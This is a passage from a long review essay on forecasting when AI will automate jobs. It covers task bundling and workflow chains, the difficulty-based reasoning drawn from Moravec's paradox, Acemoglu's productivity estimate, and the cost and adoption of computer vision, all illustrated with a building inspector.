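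The inspector's tasks may form a weak bundle, which the firm can split up. Perhaps a less qualified person could walk through the house with a checklist while AI looks up the codes and writes the report. But if people notice a cracked joist only because they know what the code requires of joists, the bundle is strong. The firm then can't separate the walk-through from knowledge of the code, and it will still need an inspector.

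Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, treats the boundaries of jobs as a trade-off. A broad job uses expensive expert time on simple tasks, while splitting it forces each new worker to reconstruct what the previous one did. A machine with standardised interfaces tends to split the job, while one that only someone who knows the context can operate tends to widen it, at least for jobs below the most expert one. Gans also finds that bundling can fail to protect junior employees, because the most expert job may survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

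A third way around the problem is to change the work so that it no longer needs the lagging skill. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that were designed for machines from the start and run around the clock with hardly any staff. AI there doesn't have to find its way through a building full of people. Kremer's theory allows for something similar, since firms can choose a simpler process with fewer tasks that might go wrong. In construction, a builder could assemble wall panels in a factory under fixed cameras and good lighting. Checking them would take far less perception than checking a half-built house, so automation could arrive before 2032 even if AI's visual perception improved no faster than expected.

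Firms can also have reason to give AI steps that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as an ordered series of steps, all of which have to be done. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in one go, a person has to check only the report. Checking it takes the same effort whether AI did one step or three, so the only drawback of adding a step is a somewhat lower chance that the whole chain succeeds. If a person did the analysis instead, the firm would have to pay for that work and break the chain. Leaving the analysis to AI may therefore be cheaper even if the person is better at it.

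This weakens the second premise of the bottleneck argument, because what counts as "good enough" depends on the neighbouring steps. It also means two jobs with the same score can have different prospects. If an inspector visits the house once and does the rest of the work at a desk, AI can do all the desk work as one chain. If the inspector has to go back twice to settle questions, the desk work splits into several short chains, and a person has to check each one.

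Demirer and colleagues tested this by combining the 2023 ratings of tasks with records of what people use Claude for. Steps done by AI are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI does a smaller share of the work in those where the exposed steps are more scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model infer it, but they found the same patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The results support the claim that the arrangement of tasks matters, but they come from a single period, so they can't show when a missing skill will stop holding up a whole job.

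### Fewer workers before the last skill arrives

This section has discussed when AI can do a job without human help. Most people who worry about automation want to know when the number of jobs will fall, which can happen much earlier.

Suppose an inspection takes ten hours, eight at the desk and two on site, a city employs 100 inspectors, and AI takes over the desk work in 2027. The same number of inspections then needs 20 inspectors, five years before AI can do the on-site work. By the same arithmetic, job A would lose 90% of its workers in 2027 and job B would lose half. The inspector's exposure score of 0.8 matches the city's 80% loss of inspectors because it measures the share of the work that AI can take over. The average skill scores of jobs A and B, 0.895 and 0.675, put the two in the right order, though the second overstates job B's loss. The minimum skill score doesn't distinguish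 between the two jobs because it is 0.40 for both.

The arithmetic assumes that people buy the same number of inspections. If the price fell to a fifth, as the hours did, all 100 inspectors would keep their jobs only if people bought five times as many inspections. Imas explains that employment grows if demand is elastic, meaning that a fall in price raises sales more than proportionally, and shrinks if demand is inelastic. Builders probably won't order many more inspections of each house because the price has fallen, but clients might well buy much more legal advice or software.

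So the averages that mislead about full automation can be a fair first guess about layoffs, at least where demand is inelastic and firms can divide the work. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a reason this guess could be too early. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Inspectors, for example, may keep writing some reports if stopping would make them worse at noticing defects, so automating the first few tasks would save little time. Automating the remaining related tasks then has a larger effect.

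### How the defenders reply

Defenders of the bottleneck view can accept that jobs may shrink early, since their claim is about full automation. On employment, they can also reply that the tasks left to people become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend the time on strategy. The service gets better and cheaper, so clients may want more of it, and the remaining tenth of the job could expand to fill the day.

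*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some experimental support for part of this. Supermarket cashiers traditionally scan goods and collect payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over the payments. When a machine took over part of the job in a field experiment, the cashiers put more effort into the task they kept. This shows that the focus mechanism can work even in a simple job with two tasks. Cashiers could still lose their jobs, because supermarkets can also automate scanning or leave it to customers.

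Whether workers benefit also depends on which tasks they keep. Autor and Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who had both spent much of their time on routine calculations and on finding discrepancies. Computers took over this work in both jobs, but Harford (2025) recounts in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. Gans explains that if software removes the easier part of a job, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the hardest part, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while wages fall. The claim that the remaining tasks gain value is therefore too simple as a promise to workers, since both groups of clerks kept some tasks but only one earned more.

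In the economy as a whole, the gain may also be temporary. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks. The faster they move, the more labour those tasks get, and the less those tasks limit output. If many former desk workers retrained as site inspectors, inspections would no longer be scarce, and inspectors' wages would presumably fall.

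The bottleneck models also imply that a job could become fully automated suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate tasks in bundles even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Imas adds that the last task is the most rewarding one to automate. In a job with twenty tasks, automating the first saves part of a worker's time, but automating the last saves the whole wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value. Rising wages in a highly exposed job are therefore weak evidence that full automation is far away, since the models predict rising wages until the last task is automated.

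If perception is all that keeps AI from doing many well-paid jobs, developers have a strong reason to work on it, and it may improve faster than its past record suggests. A forecaster who correctly identifies the lagging skill could therefore still get the date wrong by extrapolating from years when there was less to gain from improving it. In Kremer's theory, too, a bottleneck brings high returns to whoever can supply the missing skill, although he warns that markets may fail to remove bottlenecks in public goods such as roads and electricity.

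## The view that forecasts should start from how hard each task is

When forecasters can't rely on past progress in a lagging skill, Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, suggests asking how hard a task is in itself, regardless of what today's AI is good at. The human brain offers a rough standard. It does the task with limited computing power and experience, so a machine with similar resources should in principle be able to do it too.

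### Where trends stop helping

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trends are often the better guide for tasks AI already does with some competence, but that they fail for tasks it can't do or does very badly. Robotics and remote office work lacked good benchmarks in early 2025. A straight line through scores near zero might have put success decades or even centuries away, but benchmark scores rarely follow straight lines.

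Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which lists what AI could and couldn't do at the time. The table doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Someone who expected AI to keep improving at the listed skills would have missed most of what people were using it for by 2025.

This shows how much a list of current abilities can leave out, but not that a forecaster who started from difficulty would have done better. To support that claim, Erdil compares two forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, assumed that chips would keep improving, and arrived at a date of 2029. Kurzweil's date looks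 much better today, but one forecast from each method is little evidence of how reliable either method is.

### What the brain suggests about difficulty

The argument begins with computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing is worth about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second, which Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares to a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. People live for roughly a billion seconds before they turn 30, so learning everything a 30-year-old knows takes

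$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{16}) \times 10^{9} = 10^{23}\text{ to }10^{25}\text{ operations.}$$

The training of leading AI systems passed $10^{24}$ operations around 2023.

The next step in the argument is that people have to learn their skills within one lifetime, because the genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. At one byte per synapse, the brain would hold 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil uses smaller figures, 400 megabytes in one essay and a ceiling of 100 in the other, but the conclusion is the same with any of them. The genome that evolution produced has room only for a plan of the brain, a way of learning and some instincts.

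Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to computing power, data and algorithms. Current AI has at least as much computing power as a brain and is trained on far more data. Since people are still better at many tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

The human brain doesn't have better algorithms for everything. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer hard questions about them. Evolution could refine a skill only if it was old and being better at it helped people survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent, in Moravec's words "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Moravec's explanation relied on age alone. Erdil added the second condition because basic communication is also old, but evolution did little to improve it until human culture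 took off, since speaking well is of little use if nobody else can.

People misjudge how hard tasks are because they compare themselves with each other. Nearly everyone can walk across a cluttered room, so it seems easy, while chess seems hard because a champion beats everyone else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen is just much less bad. Erdil therefore proposes, as a rough guide, that the wider the gap between the best and the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI will take over a task.

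A reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than everyone else. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill like walking. An ordinary person can walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time, but wouldn't beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think. Both readers have a point. The measure is loose because there is no common unit for comparing a gap in running with a gap in chess. Tasks at work also mix old skills with new ones. Almost every building inspector can see a cracked joist, but inspectors may differ a lot in how well they know where to look.

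Erdil also expects AI to automate a task earlier if it can train on much more data than a person could ever see. Together, the two considerations imply that AI will automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of what senior managers do remotely. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons comes later. Working in person doesn't protect a job by itself, because some in-person work, such as that of teachers and pharmacists, makes few demands on perception or dexterity.

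This method puts the inspector's tasks in the same order as the exposure scores do, with desk work first and the site visit last. The two methods differ on science. Eloundou and colleagues found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models, whereas Erdil expects AI to automate scientific reasoning relatively early because evolution has done little to optimize it in humans.

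### From an order to a date

Turning difficulty into dates is much harder. Erdil says that AI already has enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, so what it lacks is an algorithm as good as the brain's. Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find one. AI developers had used somewhere between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations in total by early 2025. Physical limits suggest that evolution can't have used more than $10^{45}$. Erdil assumes that the answer is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between, and that the total will grow a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by 2030. Starting from $10^{30}$, the chance of success by then is

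$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%.$$

The figure is 16% when starting from $10^{26}$. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure is probably well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only $10^{35}$ operations, the same formula would give 60%. The formula also gives a single probability for human-level AI as a whole, so it doesn't help forecast separate dates for automating clerical work and plumbing.

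Erdil's own dates are later than this reasoning might suggest. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it within ten. Moravec's paradox is part of the reason. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. As AI moves to work that suits the brain better, its advantage in speed and cost shrinks. In November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Someone can therefore accept the whole argument about difficulty and still expect many jobs to last more than a decade.

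### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Erdil's main example of misplaced extrapolation is the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu. An abstract from April 2024, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reprinted, gives AI's effect over ten years as at most a 0.71% rise in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. The method in Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. In Erdil's reconstruction, the numbers are:

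| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to language models, by share of wages | 20% |
| Exposed tasks that are worth automating | 23% |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 30% |
| Labour's share of their total cost | 50% |

The last two figures together give a cost saving of 15%, and 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 is 0.69%, close to the figure in the abstract. Erdil gets 0.8% by first converting the 15% cost saving into a 17.6% productivity gain. Erdil also describes the result as a rise in economic output, but output could grow faster than productivity if firms also invest more.

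The 23% is the weakest number because it comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), while the 20% refers to language models. Cameras that check parts on a production line and software that drafts letters have very different costs, so there is little reason to expect the same share of tasks to be worth automating in both cases. If all the exposed language tasks were worth automating, the estimate would rise to 3%.

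Erdil mainly objects to the 20%, which is based roughly on what AI could do in 2023, though AI will probably learn to do many more tasks over ten years. This criticism is fair, but it explains less of the low estimate than Erdil implies. If AI could do every task in the economy and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 1 × 0.23 × 0.15, or 3.5%. The much larger effects Erdil expects would also require more tasks to be worth automating and bigger savings on each one. If every task were worth automating and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give 50%, but a method designed for modest changes isn't reliable for changes that large.

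Acemoglu also considers difficulty, arguing in the abstract that even 0.71% may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Success in later tasks will depend more on context, and there will be no objective measure of success to learn from. So Acemoglu uses difficulty to lower the estimate for tasks that AI can already reach, while Erdil uses it to argue that AI will reach many more. Others have kept the framework, including Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which also multiplies the savings by the share of activity affected.

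### An exposure score based on difficulty

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into a score for each occupation. Three AI models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four criteria, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate. The instructions told them to consider what a task fundamentally requires and to disregard the limits of current technology. They included these examples:

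| Criterion | Scores 0 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much trained workers differ in performance | Drawing blood | Developing trading strategies |
| How much digital data exists | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| How little unspoken know-how the task needs | Inspecting an event venue | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet |
| How small the brain's natural advantage is | Repairing plumbing | Writing software documentation |

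A task's score is the average of its four ratings, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with those that O\*NET calls core counted twice:

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\,(PV_i + DA_i + TK_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other, and the four letter pairs stand for the criteria in the order of the table.

Management, STEM and science occupations came out as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers had some of the highest scores, while riggers and power-line installers had some of the lowest. Pharmacy technicians were also near the top, but Schaal suspects this is a mistake because Gemini tended to give high scores to any job with "technician" in its title.

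This is close to the order Erdil predicted, but the rating criteria made that result almost inevitable. The fourth criterion is whether a task needs physical manipulation or several senses at once, and the second gives a low score to work that people mainly demonstrate physically. Because these criteria place manual jobs at the bottom, the index shows what Erdil's theory implies for each occupation but doesn't test the theory.

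Like the older scores, the index is an average, and counting core tasks twice does little to reveal a bottleneck. Suppose each of the inspector's eight desk tasks scores 1.5 and each of the two on-site tasks scores 0.25. The job then scores 1.25 out of 2, or 1.08 if O\*NET marks only the on-site tasks as core.

Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as support for using AI models as raters. But Schaal's scores are supposed to measure lasting difficulty, while the 2023 ratings are supposed to measure what language models could do at the time. The two may correlate because AI had already begun with the fundamentally easiest tasks, or because AI raters give high marks to anything done on a computer, whichever question they are asked.

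In a regression on nine older measures, occupations that Felten and colleagues (2021), Frey and Osborne, or Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated higher before the language-model era tend to get lower scores from Schaal. Schaal concludes that scores based on current abilities go out of date quickly. However, the regression also includes the 2023 ratings, so the negative coefficients describe only the relationship that remains after accounting for those ratings. They don't show that the old rankings run opposite to Schaal's. Schaal admits that it is too early to know whether a difficulty-based index will last longer.

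### The dispute over Moravec's paradox

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenged the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He found that nobody had tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample.

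| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, because ordinary programmers solve them every day, or to tasks that are hard for both, because nobody makes progress on them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which fit the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers overlook 90 of the 100 tasks in each of the two combinations that don't fit, the correlation among the remaining tasks is −0.82, and the paradox would be a result of what researchers find interesting.

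This is a strong objection to the popular version of Moravec's paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes that version from what Moravec probably meant, which was that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning does. Erdil's claim is also narrower than the popular one, because Erdil argues that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are related but that evolution has hidden the connection.

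The best reply to Narayanan is that labour forecasters have good reason to leave out the same two cells. Software has probably already taken over tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and tasks that nobody can do are rarely part of a job. Forecasters care about tasks that people are paid to do and that machines can't yet do. This justifies the choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that AI will learn them in the order Erdil predicts.

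The results of *CogToM* (2026) give some support to both sides. The paper tested language models on questions about what other people think, feel and perceive, and compared their accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. On most kinds of question, the models were more accurate where the experts agreed more often, which the popular version doesn't predict. In one group, however, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models scored only 30% to 80%, with their lowest scores on questions about perception. This is weak evidence about building inspectors, because answering questions about perception is different from seeing.

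Narayanan's other main argument is based on the history of computer vision, which used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, AI became dramatically better at recognising objects, using ideas largely from the 1980s and graphics chips that researchers had only recently begun to use for AI. This happened about a decade before chatbots became fluent. If evolutionary history determined the order in which AI gained skills, language should have come first, because vision is as old and as heavily selected as any skill.

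Erdil could answer that naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing, and that the internet supplied far more labelled photographs than any child looks at. Both are true, and the second follows from the theory, in which plentiful data can make up for a worse algorithm. But the second point also makes the theory less useful for forecasting. A large new dataset could allow an evolutionarily old skill to be automated sooner at any time, and whether anyone will assemble one depends more on money and interest than on evolution. Narayanan therefore calls the paradox false comfort for people who think robots are far off.

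### Mathematics as a test

Narayanan is just as doubtful about the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for AI. Reasoning programs have done well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and badly in open ones such as law or scientific research, which also call for common sense. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. Another possible limit is the lack of verifiers in open domains. An AI system can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won, but it has no similar way to check which legal arguments are good.

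Mathematics has become the most striking test of the order Erdil predicted in December 2024, which put it near the front. At the time, language models still felt like toys for serious mathematics, according to *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude over months of expert-guided work, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts it as one of two Millennium Prize problems solved with AI's help in 2026. People had solved only one of the seven in the previous 25 years.

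AI reached the highest level of mathematics while plumbing was still human work, as Erdil predicted. But the 2023 exposure ratings had also placed mathematical work among the most exposed to AI. Although they didn't predict that AI would prove famous conjectures, anyone who used them to compare the two occupations would also have ranked mathematicians above plumbers.

AI may have succeeded early in mathematics because abstract reasoning is a recent skill that evolution never refined, or because proofs can be checked much faster than the work of most other professions. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Dozens of people compiled it and several independent programs checked it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

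Someone who now calls mathematics a closed domain, and so no real test of reasoning, may be moving the goalposts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who dismiss each AI achievement and then name another that would really impress them. This complaint applies less to Narayanan, who stressed verifiers in January, before the biggest results. Erdil also wrote in 2025 that clear criteria for success make it easier to train AI on a task. Both Narayanan and Erdil think checking helps, but they differ over how far AI can get without it.

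Mathematics helps to separate the explanations because only some of the work is easy to check. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, distinguishes solving puzzles from inventing concepts, whose worth may take decades to become clear. Both are equally recent in evolutionary terms, so Erdil's theory gives no reason to expect one to lag behind the other. Yet dynomight reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but that overall productivity at mathematics has risen only about 50% because AI is still poor at some of the other steps. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that evolutionary age isn't the whole explanation.

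Some tasks are left to mathematicians for reasons other than AI failing at them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants people to decide for themselves which mathematics matters, which is a choice about ownership. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. If so, a proof that nobody can follow leaves the work unfinished, however hard the problem was.

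The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for reading more into the results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved the expected date for AI that matches the best human experts in every field to 2030 or earlier, after seeing AI's progress in domains where work is easy to check. AI research is partly checkable too, since researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores, and AI that is good at such research could work on its own weaknesses. But less than two weeks later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. The brain is very good at learning quickly from a little experience. If most desk jobs depend on this old and difficult skill, which neither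 "abstract" nor "digital" describes, Erdil's order may put them too early.

Old skills that are easy to check would provide the opposite test. A camera can confirm that a robot has folded a shirt, so if ease of checking matters most, AI could learn such work quickly even though the skills evolved long ago. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. If it does so before it can run a company, ease of checking will look like a better guide than evolutionary age to the order in which tasks are automated. The inspector's site visit would still be hard by either measure, because it relies on old skills and a missed crack may not be discovered for years.

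## The view that cost and adoption set the date

People who hold the cost and adoption view think that buying and adopting AI systems takes longer than developing their skills, so even a perfect measure of those skills would give the wrong dates for automation. Suppose an AI-controlled robot could walk through a half-built house and spot every cracked joist. The city would still have to buy the robot, the law would have to accept an inspection without a human inspector, and somebody would have to be liable for a missed crack.

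A simple formula shows what they are claiming:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{able}},\, T_{\text{pays}}) + L$$

Here $T_{\text{able}}$ is the year AI becomes able to do the work, $T_{\text{pays}}$ is the year it becomes cheaper than a worker, and $L$ is how long firms, regulators and insurers take to adapt. If AI can do the site visit in 2032 but isn't cheaper than a worker until 2038, a three-year error in the first date doesn't change the forecast. Exposure scores are at best evidence about $T_{\text{able}}$, since Epoch AI points out that most methods for predicting automation leave out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work.

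### Pricing computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate when automation pays. They give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. Automating these checks with a camera and a trained model could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than such a custom system costs.

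To repeat this calculation for the whole economy, the researchers searched O\*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that computer vision might do, such as checking trays for missing items. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system that is equally accurate. The cost has three parts:

- Engineering costs $1,765,000 at the start and about $243,000 a year for maintenance, whatever the task.
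- Data and training cost more as the required accuracy rises, and the system needs retraining every year as conditions change.
- Running the system takes computing time, at $0.34 an hour for a graphics chip.

A firm automates a task if the system costs less over five years than the workers' time, with future costs discounted at 5% a year. Engineering costs the same for five bakers as for five thousand, so automation saves money only above a certain scale. Over five years, engineering alone costs about $2.9 million and one baker's ingredient checks cost about $13,000 in wages, so a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to break even.

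Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by automating only 23% of that, the figure Acemoglu later borrowed. Most of the savings are in large firms, and the median employee works for one where almost no vision work is worth automating. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
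|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker's output | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost assumption | 33% |
| Free data and computing, with a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system for each task, shared by the whole US economy | 88% |

Sharing systems between firms makes much more difference than cheaper development, because it spreads the engineering cost over every worker who does the task. But Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread quickly. Firms may not want to release their images, selling to thousands of small customers is slow, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancers in ultrasound scans.

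They also simulated falling costs from 2022. If the cost of a whole system halved every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026, though some would still be cheaper for people to do in 2042. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even by 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, describes a burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower roll-out as lower costs or new business models make the remaining tasks worth automating.

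These figures are old, and some were weak from the start. The estimate of engineering cost, which matters most for small firms, came from a single project that predicted time series and didn't involve vision. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, a range where the researchers had no data and had to extrapolate. They also assumed that every task needs its own fine-tuned model. General models that accept images can now answer many visual questions without task-specific fine-tuning, which moves some tasks towards the lower rows of the table.

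Svanberg and colleagues tested whether their measures could explain differences in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, compared with 10.7% for the best older measure. This is respectable for measures that cover only vision, but it hardly proves that prices were the missing factor in earlier forecasts.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, models firms as choosing how much of a task to automate. It estimates that about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the firm level, mostly by having AI do part of a task. For example, a light-truck driver's vehicle check involves about 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is enough oil. AI may be able to answer most of them well at low cost, but near-perfect accuracy on all of them can cost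 many times more.

The follow-up counts savings differently and takes its data, computing and engineering costs from the 2024 study, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. More importantly, the follow-up claims that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run. If so, some tasks may never be fully automated, even if AI becomes able to do them.

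Both studies also make it harder to separate skill from cost, because their models treat AI's weakness at a skill as a high cost of reaching the required accuracy. A better measure of visual skill would therefore improve the estimate of $T_{\text{pays}}$ as well as $T_{\text{able}}$.

### From steam to electric power

Some people expect a long delay even after automation becomes profitable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In the essay on Moravec's paradox, he adds that breakthroughs may take especially long to spread because the infrastructure they need doesn't exist yet. Electric power, for instance, took about 40 years to replace steam in factories.

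The delay had more to do with the layout of factories than with the quality of electric motors. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the engine with one large motor kept the same layout and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. As Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, factories had to be physically redesigned before they could get these gains. By analogy, an inspection office that adds AI to its existing procedures might gain much less than one that reorganises around it.

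Slow deployment can also delay AI's skills. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AI in many fields improves through feedback from real use, which is one reason driverless cars took so long. $T_{\text{able}}$ then depends partly on adoption, and a forecaster can't estimate the two separately.

Still, electrification is only one case, and people remember it because it was slow. A law firm that wants AI to draft contracts doesn't need a new building. Generative AI has reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It runs on devices people already own, so trying it costs almost nothing. But Narayanan's argument is about reorganising departments, which is a much bigger step than opening a chatbot. Fast adoption by individuals shows that the first obstacle is low for desk work, but it is weak evidence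 of how long the reorganisation will take.

A later guide from AI as Normal Technology offers some support for separating skills from their effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would look like in 2026, and he was very accurate about the technology but much less so about its effects on society. This suggests that a good forecast of skills isn't enough to predict their effects. It is also a problem for the adoption view. If adoption is harder to predict than skills, forecasters who focus on it may know what determines the date and still be unable to estimate it.

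### Work that is hard to check or easy to attack

Some reasons for delay might also remain after AI's skills improve. Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that AI's gains are uneven both because its skills are uneven and because using it is riskier in some tasks than others. As AI improves, it should make fewer mistakes, but people will still try to deceive it or break into it, and a more capable system may let them do more damage. The gains could therefore stay uneven even after the skills have evened out.

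Chawla and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations, and human experts checked a subset. The models rated, from 0 to 5, how much time or money an expert would save by using AI, after allowing for the effort of checking its work. They also rated the added risk of harm. Average savings ratings ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across the occupations, while average risk ratings ranged more widely, from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had almost the same savings ratings, at 3.71 and 3.74, but their risk ratings were 3.58 and 2.69.

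Security work had the worst balance of risk and savings. For nearly half of an information security engineer's tasks, the risk clearly exceeded the savings. One of these tasks is watching a network for intruders, where a missed attack can do serious harm and the attacker can craft inputs to fool the AI. Of the 74 tasks with high risk, only one also had high savings.

The ratings support the claim that risk differs between tasks with similar savings, but they come from a single point in time, so they don't show that the differences will last. Subtracting a risk of 3 from a saving of 4 also has no clear meaning, because the two scales have no common unit. As a further check, Chawla and colleagues note that people rarely use Claude for the high-risk tasks. This could be because risk deters use, but it could also be because only about one task in eight was high-risk to begin with.

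Even so, the argument accounts for incentives to cheat, which exposure scores miss. A firm may automate one task but keep a person on another that requires the same skill at the same level, because someone has a reason to deceive whoever does the second. An inspector's work is an example, since a builder who has cut corners would like to hide it.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The main evidence against a long wait is how quickly the price of AI is falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

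The fastest scenario in *Beyond AI Exposure* has costs halving every year. If the price of a whole vision system instead fell 13-fold a year, the engineering cost would drop from $2.9 million to about $17,000 in two years, and the system would be worth buying even for the five-person bakery. Cost would then delay automation very little.

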